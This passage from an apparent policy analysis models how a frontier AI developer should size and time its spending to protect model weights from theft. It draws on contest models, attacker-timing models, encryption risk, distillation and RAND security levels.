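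Resetting at fixed intervals works badly against an attacker who learns when the last reset happened, because the attacker can return immediately afterwards and stay until the next one. Van Dijk and colleagues found that the defender does better with random intervals, since knowing the time of the last reset then gives the attacker no advantage. In their experiments, the defender did better still by waiting a fixed time after each reset and then adding a random delay.

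FlipIt describes an attacker's foothold better than it describes stolen weights, because a developer can regain control of a server but cannot recover copied files. Suppose the thief in the 20-day example keeps what it has copied, the developer resets its systems at random every 10 days on average, and the thief needs 10 days to get back in each time. The theft then takes about 40 days on average. If the chance of detection is 5 per cent each day, including while the thief is locked out, the thief's chance of escape falls from 36 to about 16 per cent. If the thief could get back in within an hour, the resets would make almost no difference.

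### Thieves who wait

A thief who is waiting for a better model sends nothing out, so limits on outbound data and checks on the model's answers cannot reveal the thief, and the developer has to find the thief's foothold in its network.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled how long such an attacker should wait. They use three quantities:

- Stakes are what the attacker would gain by using its access now. It knows the current stakes but only the odds of future ones.
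- Stealth (*S*) is the chance that the access will still work next year if the attacker uses it.
- Persistence (*P*) is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker does not use it.

The attacker sets a threshold and uses its access whenever the stakes reach it. Let *a* be the chance that they do so in a given year, *G* the average stakes when they do, and *w* the discount that makes next year's gains worth less than this year's. The access is then worth:

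*V* = *aG* / [(1 − *wP*) + *aw*(*P* − *S*)]

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, the discount is 0.9 and stealth is 0.5. With a persistence of 0.95, the best threshold is 3. The stakes reach it two-thirds of the time and average 4.5 when they do, so *V* is 3 ÷ 0.415, or 7.23. A threshold of 4 is almost as good, at 7.19.

If the developer hunts for footholds and cuts persistence to 0.60, the attacker's best threshold falls to 1, so it steals whatever it can immediately instead of waiting. The value of its access falls to 6.36.

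Catching thefts in progress has the opposite effect on timing, because it lowers stealth:

| Persistence | Stealth | Attacker's threshold | Value of its access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 3 | 7.23 |
| 0.60 | 0.5 | 1 | 6.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 4 | 5.18 |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 2 | 4.39 |

An attacker that expects to lose its access after one theft saves that access for something important. In this example, better detection of thefts reduces the value of the access by 28 per cent, hunting reduces it by 12 per cent, and the two together reduce it by 39 per cent.

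A yearly persistence of 0.60 requires only a 0.14 per cent chance of removing the foothold each day, so it need not involve intensive hunting. At 0.95, the daily chance is 0.014 per cent. Fixing flaws also lowers persistence, even if the developer does not know that anyone is exploiting them.

Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that, over three years, researchers independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws found in two popular web browsers. Access that depended on one such flaw could therefore have lasted for years. The figure is more than a decade old, and AI models that find flaws quickly have probably shortened the time such access lasts.

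In the model, a criminal who sells stolen data should act at once, because the stakes are much the same every year. A state may value a few rare opportunities far more than the rest, which gives it a reason to wait. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, an attacker with a persistence of 0.95 and a stealth of 0.5 waits until the stakes reach at least 16. Cutting persistence to 0.60 lowers the threshold to 2 and reduces the value of the access by 32 per cent, so hunting for footholds matters most against states.

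The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, fits the predictions. It depended on four previously unknown software flaws, and its makers would have lost their access if anyone had fixed them. They also designed it to be hard to notice, and it escaped detection for 17 months. Its low persistence and high stealth gave them strong reason to use it early, and they apparently did.

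Applying Axelrod and Iliev's model to a real developer would require estimates of stealth and persistence that nobody has. Paulson and Griffin's *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* proposes an alternative with fewer hard-to-measure quantities. A bigger problem for model weights is that Axelrod and Iliev draw each year's stakes independently, whereas frontier models tend to become more valuable with each generation.

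In *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, Chinese intelligence believes in mid-2026 that it can steal the weights of Agent-1, the best model of an American company called OpenBrain. It may be able to do so only once, because the company would notice and improve its security. Stealing the model could speed up China's AI research by nearly 50 per cent. China's leaders have to choose between stealing it now and waiting for a better one, at the risk that OpenBrain strengthens its security first. They eventually steal Agent-1's successor, Agent-2.

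Faster progress in AI gives a thief more reason to wait. Suppose a thief can steal only once and values this year's model at $10 billion and next year's at $20 billion. With a discount factor of 0.9 and persistence *P*, waiting is worth 0.9 × *P* × $20 billion, or $18 billion × *P*, so the thief should wait if persistence is above 56 per cent. If next year's model were worth only $15 billion, the cut-off would be 74 per cent. Reducing persistence to 60 per cent would therefore cause the thief to act now in the second case but not in the first.

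If the developer's losses equal the thief's gains, hunting that lowers persistence from 0.95 to 0.60 in the $20 billion case cuts the expected loss from $19 billion to $12 billion. Below 0.56, the thief takes the $10 billion model immediately, so further hunting has no effect. The developer should then spend its next dollar on limiting and detecting outbound data.

The example also suggests a risk in building SL5 openly over several years. A thief who knows when its access will end has a reason to steal the weights before then. The developer should have good monitoring before it announces a major upgrade, and should keep the completion date private if it can.

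### Encrypted files kept for later

Encryption protects weights only until a thief can break it. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that "adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". They have long expected quantum computers to break some widely used encryption.

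The warning followed the AI companies' discoveries about breaking encryption. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* quotes a US official as saying that the discoveries were separate from highly theoretical findings Anthropic had published that week. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) points out that the NSA and two other agencies did not specify in their joint statement which systems the discoveries affect.

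A developer cannot tell from the public statements whether its stored weights are at risk. Experts told Hindustan Times they were concerned about a type of encryption widely used for traffic between programs. Companies usually encrypt stored files with a different type, which specialists expect to resist quantum computers better. If the weaknesses are in the first type, weights that a thief recorded moving between data centres are probably more exposed than files copied from storage. But stored files would also be exposed if the developer had used the first type to protect their keys.

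The longer a thief takes to decrypt a stolen model, the less the developer loses. Suppose the loss would be $10 billion if the model were decrypted today, and that it halves every year as better models appear. It would be $5 billion if decryption took one year and about $300 million if it took five. Officials in the US and elsewhere want organisations to move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers by 2031, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, though one academic it quotes thinks usable quantum computers could arrive sooner. Decryption in 2027 would be far worse for the developer's finances than decryption in 2031. A delay is less reassuring for the public, because a model that can help someone make a weapon will still be able to do so in five years.

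A thief copying encrypted files has to get past the same outbound limits and monitoring as one copying unencrypted files. A developer that discovers the copying may wrongly treat it as a near miss because the thief can't read the files yet. Changing the keys or upgrading the encryption afterwards protects only the originals. Philip Reiner, whose institute hosts the SL5 Task Force, told CBS News that data already stolen "is now on an even tighter clock than before".

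Adaptive defence therefore works poorly for encryption, because a developer has to upgrade before an attacker copies the encrypted data. The new standards already exist, so a developer can start without waiting for a pilot or a new generation of chips, though CBS News notes that the work is not always easy, cheap or quick. The NSA advises isolating and monitoring any system that its operator cannot fix immediately. The new encryption may not last. CBS News describes Anthropic's finding as a method that quantum computers could use even against the newer standards, although such attacks remain largely hypothetical. It makes sense for a developer to pay a little more for systems that let it replace the encryption again without rebuilding everything around it.

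## How attackers' and defenders' resources set the odds of theft

A thief who runs into stronger monitoring can hire more people, buy better tools or give up. Gordon and Loeb's budget formula leaves out this response because only the defender chooses how much to spend. A contest model includes it by letting both sides choose their spending. A developer can use such a model to estimate how the odds of theft change as its weights become more valuable or attackers become more efficient, and how much protection would deter a thief who weighs the costs.

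### The contest model

Let *d* be the developer's spending on protection and *a* the thief's spending on the attack. The thief's relative productivity, *k*, is the number of dollars of protection that one dollar of attack offsets. The chance of theft is:

*ka* / (*ka* + *d*)

If *k* is 1, equal spending gives each side an even chance. If *k* is 4, the thief gets an even chance by spending a quarter as much as the developer. Economists call this form a Tullock contest.

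Now let *V* be what the weights are worth to the thief, whose expected profit is *V* × *ka*/(*ka* + *d*) − *a*. One more dollar of attack raises the expected gain by *kdV*/(*ka* + *d*)², so the thief should keep spending until this equals 1. That happens when *ka* + *d* is the square root of *kdV*, which makes the thief's best spending:

*a** = (√(*kdV*) − *d*)/*k*

At that level of spending, the chance of theft is:

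1 − √(*d*/(*kV*))

The chance of theft reaches zero at the deterrence point, where *d* = *kV*. Beyond it, even the first dollar a thief spent would bring in less than a dollar.

Suppose the weights are worth $1 billion to the thief, far less than the $10 billion the hypothetical developer would lose. The thief might value them less because it has few computers to run the model on or few customers to sell it to.

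| Developer's spending | Thief's spending (*k* = 1) | Chance of theft (*k* = 1) | Thief's spending (*k* = 4) | Chance of theft (*k* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $160 million | 80% | $90 million | 90% |
| $160 million | $240 million | 60% | $160 million | 80% |
| $640 million | $160 million | 20% | $240 million | 60% |
| $1 billion | None | 0% | $250 million | 50% |
| $2.25 billion | None | 0% | $188 million | 25% |
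| $4 billion | None | 0% | None | 0% |

A developer that spends $640 million faces a 20 per cent chance of theft if *k* is 1 and 60 per cent if *k* is 4. In the table, better protection at first makes the thief spend more to keep its chances up. Attack spending peaks when the developer spends a quarter of what it would take to deter the thief. More intense attacks after an upgrade therefore don't necessarily mean that the upgrade failed.

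The formula fails for very small budgets, since it implies that a thief could take unprotected weights for a cent. The developer's *d* therefore has to include everything that already hinders a thief, as well as new purchases.

### When deterrence is worth its price

A developer that would lose *L* in a theft wants to minimise its security budget *d* plus its expected loss. Deterrence is the cheapest choice if *L* is at least 2*kV*. Otherwise the best budget is *L*²/(4*kV*), which leaves some risk of theft.

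With a loss of $10 billion, the hypothetical developer should spend $1 billion on deterrence if *k* is 1, and $4 billion if *k* is 4. If *k* were 10, deterrence would cost $10 billion, so the developer would do best to spend $2.5 billion and accept a 50 per cent chance of theft. As attackers become more productive, the best budget rises and then falls.

These budgets are much larger than the $347 million from Gordon and Loeb's formula, partly because they are based on the assumption that a capable thief is certainly interested. If *k* is 4 and there is a 50 per cent chance that such a thief exists, the best budget falls from $4 billion to about $1.6 billion. At that budget, a thief who did exist would succeed 37.5 per cent of the time.

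### Why faster repair does not save a copied file

A defender can also limit the damage after a break-in. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) let the defender pay for both discovery and repair. In their Stackelberg model, the defender commits first, and the attacker sees that choice before responding. The paper is about attacks on AI systems in general, such as malicious instructions hidden in a document that an AI assistant reads, not about stolen weights.

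The defender and attacker race to find the same flaw. The attacker wins with probability *ra*/(*ra* + *m*), where *a* is its search effort, *r* its productivity and *m* the defender's rate of discovery. If the attacker wins, it gains *v* for each unit of time until the defender repairs the system, which happens at rate μ. With a cost of *c* per unit of effort, the attacker gives up when:

*m*μ ≥ *vr*/*c*

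If μ and *c* are both 1, this is the contest model in different notation. Otherwise, doubling the speed of repair halves the rate of discovery the defender needs to deter attackers.

Majumdar and Chavan use made-up units to illustrate the benefit of being able to pay for both discovery and repair. In one case, a defender that could pay for both bought a discovery rate of 1.21 and a repair rate of 2.30. A defender whose repair rate stayed at 1 bought a discovery rate of 2.78. Both faced a 58 per cent chance of a break-in, but the average time under the attacker's control was 0.25 for the first defender and 0.58 for the second.

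For model weights, that gain disappears, because the thief keeps the file however quickly the developer closes the hole. Suppose the attacker in this example wanted a file worth as much as one unit of access time. The first defender would face a 72.5 per cent chance of theft, and the second would still face 58 per cent. A developer that copied the first defender's budget would spend too little on discovery. Fast repair helps to protect weights only if the thief is taking the file in pieces and the repair comes before the last piece leaves.

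Finding every flaw in a system can take a long time. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and each week's tests have a 5 per cent chance of finding each one. If every repair works and stays in place, Majumdar and Chavan's formula guarantees at least a 95 per cent chance that no flaws remain after 149 weeks. Raising the weekly chance to 20 per cent cuts this to 35 weeks. A system that keeps growing may never be free of flaws, because new ones can appear as fast as testers remove old ones.

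### What the weights are worth to a thief

*V* is the advantage that stolen weights would give a thief over its next-best option, which might be distillation.

In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six China-based companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Townsend (2026) explains in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that a distiller may want to learn how a model reasons as well as collect its answers.

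Developers' defences against distillation do little to keep distillers from using conversations that legitimate customers have already had. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign companies buy logs of such conversations, and that grey-market services help users get around geographical restrictions.

Suppose a model is worth $1 billion to a rival, and the rival could spend $100 million on distillation to get a weaker model worth $600 million. Distillation would leave the rival $500 million better off, so stealing the weights is worth only another $500 million. If *k* is 1, a developer that spends $640 million on protection deters the theft. If the developer then blocked distillation completely, *V* would return to $1 billion and the chance of theft would rise from zero to 20 per cent. Blocking distillation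 might still be worthwhile to protect the developer's sales.

For some thieves, distillation is a poor substitute for stealing the weights. A developer can have its model refuse dangerous questions, which makes the abilities behind those answers hard to copy. It can also keep a model for its own research and sell no access to it. Thiergart and colleagues treat the outputs of such a model as something to protect, because a thief could use them for distillation. A state that wanted the model's hacking or research ability might have no good alternative to stealing the weights.

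A competent rival can also catch up by itself, so stealing weights mainly saves it time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better methods halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $350 million to match in a year and $125 million in two.

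The Chinese company DeepSeek shows how hard it is to measure that alternative. It reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Tom's Hardware reports speculation that DeepSeek distilled American models, so its progress may not have been wholly independent.

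### The cost of running a stolen model

Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that the cost of running stolen weights could make them much less valuable. Developers had begun to improve results by having models do far more computation for each answer. OpenAI's o3, for example, could use 10,000 times as much as the company's smallest reasoning model.

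RAND estimated in 2024 that generating a thousand tokens cost less than half a cent. If an answer of that length took 10,000 times as much computing, it could cost up to $50. A thief serving millions of customers would then spend much more running the model than it saved by not training it.

Ord also points out that a stolen model loses value as training becomes cheaper. He estimates that the cost of training a given model falls about fourfold a year, counting better chips and methods. If *V* fell at that rate, weights worth $1 billion to a thief today would be worth $250 million in a year. With a *k* of 4, the cost of deterrence would fall from $4 billion to $1 billion.

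The argument depends on developers using most of their additional computing to produce answers while training runs stay about the same size. They may instead use it to train better models. Google DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero did this by searching through possible moves and training its network to predict the results. On the Elo scale used to rate players, it reached 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The lower score is about the level of a human professional, so anyone who stole the network could have had a professional-level player without running any search.

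OpenAI was still planning large training runs in 2026, so Ord's condition has not fully held. High running costs protect weights better against commercial rivals than against spies, because a company competing for customers would need billions of answers, while an intelligence service might be willing to pay $50 each for a few thousand answers about an adversary's software.

### Stealing the methods instead

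An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of know-how, such as a new training method, that makes AI systems better or cheaper. Unlike stolen weights, which give a thief one model to use immediately, a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it.

For a well-equipped rival, insights may therefore substitute for weights, and could be more valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal insights, six of which are not in RAND's list for weights. The experts worried most about people giving information away, and some of the most important insights are short enough to leak in a phone call or a conversation at a party.

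A thief who cannot use an insight may still sell it to someone who can. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them, which raises *V* for a rival that trains its own models.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at SL4 and its insights only to the equivalent of SL2, if it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights. That makes sense if the main threat is a group with few computers, but a leading state may simply steal the insights instead.

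### How AI changes attackers' productivity

Nobody has measured *k* for a frontier developer, and AI can raise or lower it. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the evidence and concluded that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Defenders were using AI to detect threats but were not yet widely using it to prioritize and fix flaws.

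At the time, most AI attacks on computer systems were still research demonstrations, but attacks on people were already common. The review cites studies that found a 135 per cent rise in social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) and a 260 per cent rise in voice phishing since ChatGPT came into use. This suggests that attacking a developer through its staff may become cheaper before other routes do.

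The review's evidence on technical ability quickly became outdated. The review left out finding weaknesses in cryptography because AI could not do that at the time. The encryption-breaking software of December 2026 and the Hugging Face incident both came after the review.

These events show what the best models can do, but not how much those models raise *k*. A frontier developer has its newest model before any attacker does and can use it to look for weaknesses in its own security. Guo and colleagues recommend giving other defenders early access too. If a thief took the model, the developer would lose this advantage, and the thief could use the model to attack the developer's next one.

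*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an arms race in which attacker and defender both invest in AI. The attacker's AI strengthens its attacks and also weakens the defender's AI, for instance by learning to evade its detectors. Suppose an attack would succeed 20 per cent of the time if neither side used AI, and the defender's AI alone would cut this to 3 per cent. Under Bono's formula, an attacker that used AI to double its strength would succeed 6 per cent of the time. If its AI also halved the effectiveness of the defender's AI, the attacker would succeed 10 per cent of the time.

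Without AI of its own, the defender would face a 33 per cent chance of theft, so its investment in AI is still worthwhile. But a budget based on the original 3 per cent would be too small. A company can recover part of the difference by using AI to attack its own systems, but Bono argues that it cannot recover all of it, because an attacker can exploit a flaw immediately, while a defender has to fix it without breaking anything else.

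Bono finds that the attacker's advantage depends heavily on whether a warning in one system helps the defender detect an intrusion in another. Suppose the developer's security team has a fixed capacity to examine warnings and, for illustration, that each of RAND's 38 attack vectors is a separate place to watch. If the warnings are unconnected, the attacker's initial relative advantage is 38 times what it would be with one place to watch. Sharing 10 per cent of each warning's value across the others reduces the multiple to about eight, and full sharing removes the increase entirely. Connecting the monitoring systems a developer already has may therefore do more good than buying another one.

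The model has not been fitted to real attacks. Bono also measures AI by how intensively each side uses it rather than by dollars spent, since companies differ in how much protection they get for their money. The same caution applies to *d* in the contest model, because a developer that wastes half its security budget has less protection than its spending implies.

### States that do not count costs

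The contest model assumes that a thief will stop when an attack no longer pays. A state may instead give its intelligence service a budget and a target. RAND's definitions of attackers, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce, include a maximum budget for each operation. If the developer spends $640 million and the attacker spends its whole budget, the chance of theft is:

| Attacker | Budget for one operation | *k* = 1 | *k* = 4 |
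|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal syndicate | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Leading state, standard operation | $10 million | 1.5% | 5.9% |
| Leading state, top priority | $1 billion | 61% | 86% |

The risk of theft from standard operations grows with repeated attempts. Ten attempts a year would have a 14 per cent chance of at least one success if *k* is 1 and a 45 per cent chance if *k* is 4, assuming that the attempts are independent. They probably would not be, since a defence that stops one attempt may well stop similar ones.

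A state that spent $1 billion for a 61 per cent chance of getting weights worth $1 billion would expect to lose $390 million. A company would not do this, but a state might if it thought the weights were worth more than their commercial value. In the contest model, $1 billion would be the best amount for the state to spend if *V* were about $4.2 billion, and the developer would have to spend that amount to deter it.

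If the state would spend $1 billion regardless, there is no deterrence point. More protection would still lower its chances, but slowly. Cutting them to 20 per cent would take $4 billion if *k* is 1 and $16 billion if *k* is 4.

### Other routes and old access

A thief can also respond to protection by choosing another route. Suppose the developer divides $640 million equally among four routes, and each dollar protects only one of them. A thief who needs just one route faces $160 million of protection instead of $640 million. With a *k* of 1, the chance of theft rises from 20 to 60 per cent, as if *k* had risen to 4. Bringing it back to 20 per cent would cost the developer $2.56 billion. Spending on measures that cover many routes at once, such as an outbound limit, is therefore worth more than spending the same amount on one route.

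Making a thief switch methods may still help. Bono expects a state with a valuable target to keep attacking after its complex operations stop being worthwhile, but with simpler and less powerful methods. The developer gains to the extent that those methods work less often. The thief could also move to another developer, in which case the first developer's spending would have protected it partly by shifting the risk to a competitor.

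Access an attacker already has is a more serious problem for the model. RAND assumes the most capable states can draw on access built up over decades, which they have already paid for. Suppose a state's existing access would have cost $300 million to build and *k* is 1. If the developer spends $640 million on protection, the state has a 32 per cent chance of success without spending anything more. If the developer spends $1 billion, the supposed deterrence point, the state still has a 23 per cent chance. The developer cannot deter spending that happened years ago, so it has to find and remove the access.

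### Stopping at SL3 or SL4

RAND's security levels do not specify a probability of theft. For illustration, the spending figures below assume that reaching a level means holding the matching attacker's chance of success in one operation to 5 per cent, and that *k* is 1. The figures are calculated from the contest formula and are not estimates of what the levels cost.

| Level | Spending | $1 million criminal attack | $10 million state attack | $1 billion state attack |
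|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | $19 million | 5% | 34% | 98% |
| SL4 | $190 million | 0.5% | 5% | 84% |
| SL5 | $19 billion | Under 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |

A developer that stops at SL3 is well protected against criminals, but a leading state still has a one-in-three chance of stealing the weights with an ordinary operation. Moving to SL4 costs another $171 million and prevents about $2.9 billion of expected loss if a state makes one such attempt. The upgrade is therefore worthwhile if the chance of an attempt during the year is above 6 per cent. If security overhead and delay raised the upgrade's full cost to $1 billion, that threshold would be 34 per cent.

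SL4 does little against a state that makes the theft a top priority. By the same formula, SL5 would cost $19 billion, nearly twice what the developer would lose from a theft, so the developer could not justify reaching SL5 by buying more of the same protection. It would need measures that make each dollar spent on an attack less effective, such as taking the weights off any network that an outsider can reach. If those measures cut *k* from 1 to 0.05, SL5 would cost $950 million. The draft SL5 standard is broadly an attempt to reduce *k* in this way, though nobody knows how far its measures would reduce it.

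A developer can also match the security level to the age of the model. A standard $10 million operation pays for itself against SL3 if the weights are worth more than $29 million to the state, and against SL4 if they are worth more than $200 million. A model that starts out worth $1 billion and loses value at Ord's fourfold rate falls below the SL4 figure after about 14 months and below the SL3 figure after two and a half years. From then on, SL3 would be enough to deter a state that weighed costs, although the model might still be dangerous in the hands of someone who wanted to misuse it.

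## How security budgets should follow compute spending

A model loses value as it ages, but its successor usually costs far more to train. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) say in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At those rates, a developer's compute spending would quadruple in between 13 months and two years, so a security budget set for one model could be badly out of date by the next.

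More compute generally produces a more valuable model, which raises both the loss from a theft and the thief's reward. Security also reduces the useful work chips do, because they must wait for data to be encrypted or code to be checked. A larger compute budget therefore raises both the benefit of security and the amount of compute lost to it.

In the examples below, the hypothetical developer that would lose $10 billion in a theft spends $20 billion a year on compute. The examples assume the loss stays at half of annual compute spending as both grow. These figures are illustrative.

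### Three scaling rules

Gordon and Loeb's formula, which weighs spending against expected loss, gave this developer a budget of $347 million. If compute spending and the loss from a theft both quadruple, the formula gives $794 million. The budget grows roughly as the square root of the loss, because each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. As a percentage of compute spending, the security budget falls from 1.7 to 1.0 per cent. The remaining chance of theft also falls, from 4.5 to 2.2 per cent, but the remaining expected loss doubles to $894 million.

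In the contest model, thieves try harder when the weights are worth more, whereas the square-root rule assumes their effort stays the same. Suppose the weights are worth $1 billion to a thief and the developer spends $640 million on protection. If attack and defence dollars are equally productive, the chance of theft is 20 per cent. If the weights become worth $4 billion and the developer doesn't change its budget, the chance rises to 60 per cent. Raising the budget by the multiple the square-root rule gives, to $1.46 billion, still leaves it at about 40 per cent. To get back to 20 per cent, the developer has to spend $2.56 billion, four times the original amount. This is the proportional rule, which keeps security spending at a constant share of compute spending.

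The threshold rule applies when partial protection is useless. The package in the earlier example cost $1.5 billion and cut the chance of theft from 20 to 2 per cent, so it is worth buying once the loss from a theft exceeds $8.3 billion ($1.5 billion ÷ 0.18). A second package at the same price that cut the chance from 2 to 0.2 per cent would reduce the risk by only a tenth as much, so it would be worth buying only once the loss reached $83 billion. The budget should therefore stay at $1.5 billion while the loss is between $8.3 billion and $83 billion.

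| Compute per year | Loss from theft | Square-root rule | Proportional rule | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $5 billion | $216 million (2.2%) | $320 million (3.2%) | None |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | $347 million (1.7%) | $640 million (3.2%) | $1.5 billion (7.5%) |
| $80 billion | $40 billion | $794 million (1.0%) | $2.56 billion (3.2%) | $1.5 billion (1.9%) |
| $320 billion | $160 billion | $1.69 billion (0.5%) | $10.24 billion (3.2%) | $3 billion (0.9%) |

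The percentages are shares of compute spending. At $20 billion of compute, the highest budget in the table is about four times the lowest. At $320 billion, the highest budget is about six times the lowest, and a different rule produces it.

### How thieves respond to a bigger prize

The choice between the square-root and proportional rules depends mainly on whether a thief will spend more to steal a more valuable model. A criminal gang with $1 million can't spend $4 million just because the model has improved, so the square-root rule is reasonable for criminals. A company or state that weighs costs against gains will spend more, so the developer needs the proportional rule to keep pace.

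State attackers may also raise their spending in jumps. By RAND's figures, a leading state could spend a hundred times more on attacking a model if it moves the attack from its standard operations to its top priorities, even if the developer's compute has only doubled. The threshold rule fits this case, though the developer will not know exactly where the state's threshold lies.

The proportional rule also works only if attackers don't become more productive. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government finding that the best public AI models of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack on a company as the best models 18 months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65, although no model finished the attack and their activity was fairly easy to detect. If attackers' productivity doubled while the weights' value quadrupled, the developer would need eight times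 its original budget to keep the odds of theft constant. For a developer spending $80 billion on compute, that would be $5.12 billion, or 6.4 per cent of compute spending.

The value of stolen weights doesn't always rise with the developer's compute spending either. A thief gains little by stealing weights if anyone can download a model nearly as good. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and planned to publish the weights that month. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, British and American government testers gave it 41 flaws in browser software to exploit. It never gained full control, while the most capable closed models did so with about 20 of the flaws on average. For hacking, stolen weights from those closed models would still have been worth much more than Kimi K3's free ones. If that gap closed, a developer could quadruple its compute without making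 its model any more attractive to steal.

Export controls can give a foreign government more to gain from stealing model weights, even if the developer's compute spending stays the same, because the government can no longer buy access to the models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone.

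In the contest model, a developer that has already spent enough to deter the thief needs to spend nothing more if its own loss from theft rises but the thief's reward doesn't. So before raising its security budget in line with compute, a developer should ask who would gain from the better AI model and what they could get without stealing it.

### A model in which defence follows deployment

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a company that chooses its security budget and how widely to use AI at the same time. The model covers firms that deploy AI in their own operations rather than developers that guard weights. One example would be a bank that gives an AI system access to its customers' records. The model is still useful here because it combines proportional and square-root growth.

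Let *A* be the extent of deployment, θ the AI's capability, λ the severity of the loss from a breach, and *d* the firm's security spending. Choi uses a contest formula in which the chance of a breach is *A*/(*A* + *d*), because each new AI agent or connection gives attackers another way in. A breach causes a loss of λ*A*θ, because wider deployment spreads the damage and more capable systems tend to get more access. The expected loss is therefore λ*A*²θ/(*A* + *d*).

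The firm should add security until one more unit of spending prevents one unit of loss, which happens when λ*A*²θ/(*A* + *d*)² equals 1. The best budget is:

*d** = *A*(√(λθ) − 1)

If λθ is 1 or less, the best budget is zero. Above that, doubling deployment doubles the best budget, while the chance of a breach stays at 1/√(λθ). The best amount of defence per unit of deployment rises with capability, from one unit when λθ is 4 to three units when λθ is 16.

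The firm also decides how widely to deploy. Its benefit is (θ + μ)*A* − *A*²/2, where μ measures how well its organisation can make use of AI and the last term is the rising cost of fitting AI into more of its work. When λθ is at least 1, the best deployment is θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ). With a λ of 2 and a μ of 3, in made-up units, the results are:

| Capability (θ) | Best deployment | Defence per unit of deployment | Total defence | Chance of a breach |
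|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.17 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 71% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 8 | 4.00 | 3 | 12.00 | 25% |

The 100 per cent in the first row means the firm leaves the extra exposure from AI undefended, not that a breach is certain. As capability rises from 0.5 to 2, the firm uses less AI because the cost of securing it grows faster than its benefit. Choi calls this the "deployment paradox". A firm in the first row would reject a free upgrade to any capability below 4.5.

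The paradox holds only if more capable systems get more access. Choi cites surveys in which most organisations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed, but acknowledges that the surveys do not show that access rises with capability. A firm can avoid the paradox by limiting what each system can access.

For a frontier developer, the analogue of deployment is the number of places and people with access to the weights. If the developer spends its extra compute budget on more data centres, each with its own staff and suppliers, its security budget should grow in proportion. If it spends the money on training a better model at the same sites, the security budget can grow more slowly, roughly as the square root of the loss from a theft once that loss is large. Keeping the weights on a few monitored systems, as RAND recommends, therefore also helps keep the security budget from growing as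 fast as compute spending.

### What lost throughput costs

The budgets in the scaling table leave out the compute that security uses. If security measures cut the output of $20 billion of compute by 5 per cent, the developer loses $1 billion worth of computing a year, almost three times the $347 million budget. Replacing the lost output would cost slightly more, about $1.05 billion, because the replacement chips would also run 5 per cent slower.

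This overhead doesn't become more affordable as compute spending grows. If a theft would cost half of annual compute spending, a measure with a 5 per cent overhead has to cut the chance of theft by 10 percentage points to pay for itself, whether the developer spends $20 billion or $320 billion. Under the square-root rule, the overhead also makes the relative fall in security's share of compute spending much smaller. When compute spending grows from $20 billion to $80 billion, that share falls from 6.7 to 6.0 per cent with the overhead, compared with 1.7 to 1.0 per cent without it.

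Confidential computing has the best-measured overhead. It is a set of hardware features that encrypt a model's weights and data whenever they leave the protected parts of a machine. It is meant to stop someone who controls the host computer, such as a cloud provider's employee, from reading the weights. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and elsewhere to rank possible improvements in AI security, and the experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance.

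In confidential computing mode, an accelerator calculates at almost full speed, and the delays come from moving data and commands between chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that each command from the main processor to the accelerator took about 12 millionths of a second longer. One common program sent about 185 commands to produce one token for each of eight users, so the delays added 2.3 thousandths of a second to a step that had taken 4.5. A developer can avoid most of this delay by sending the commands together.

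The measured reductions in throughput on Nvidia's Blackwell chips were:

| Test | Work | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Running a large model on four or eight chips, well configured | 1.5–3% |
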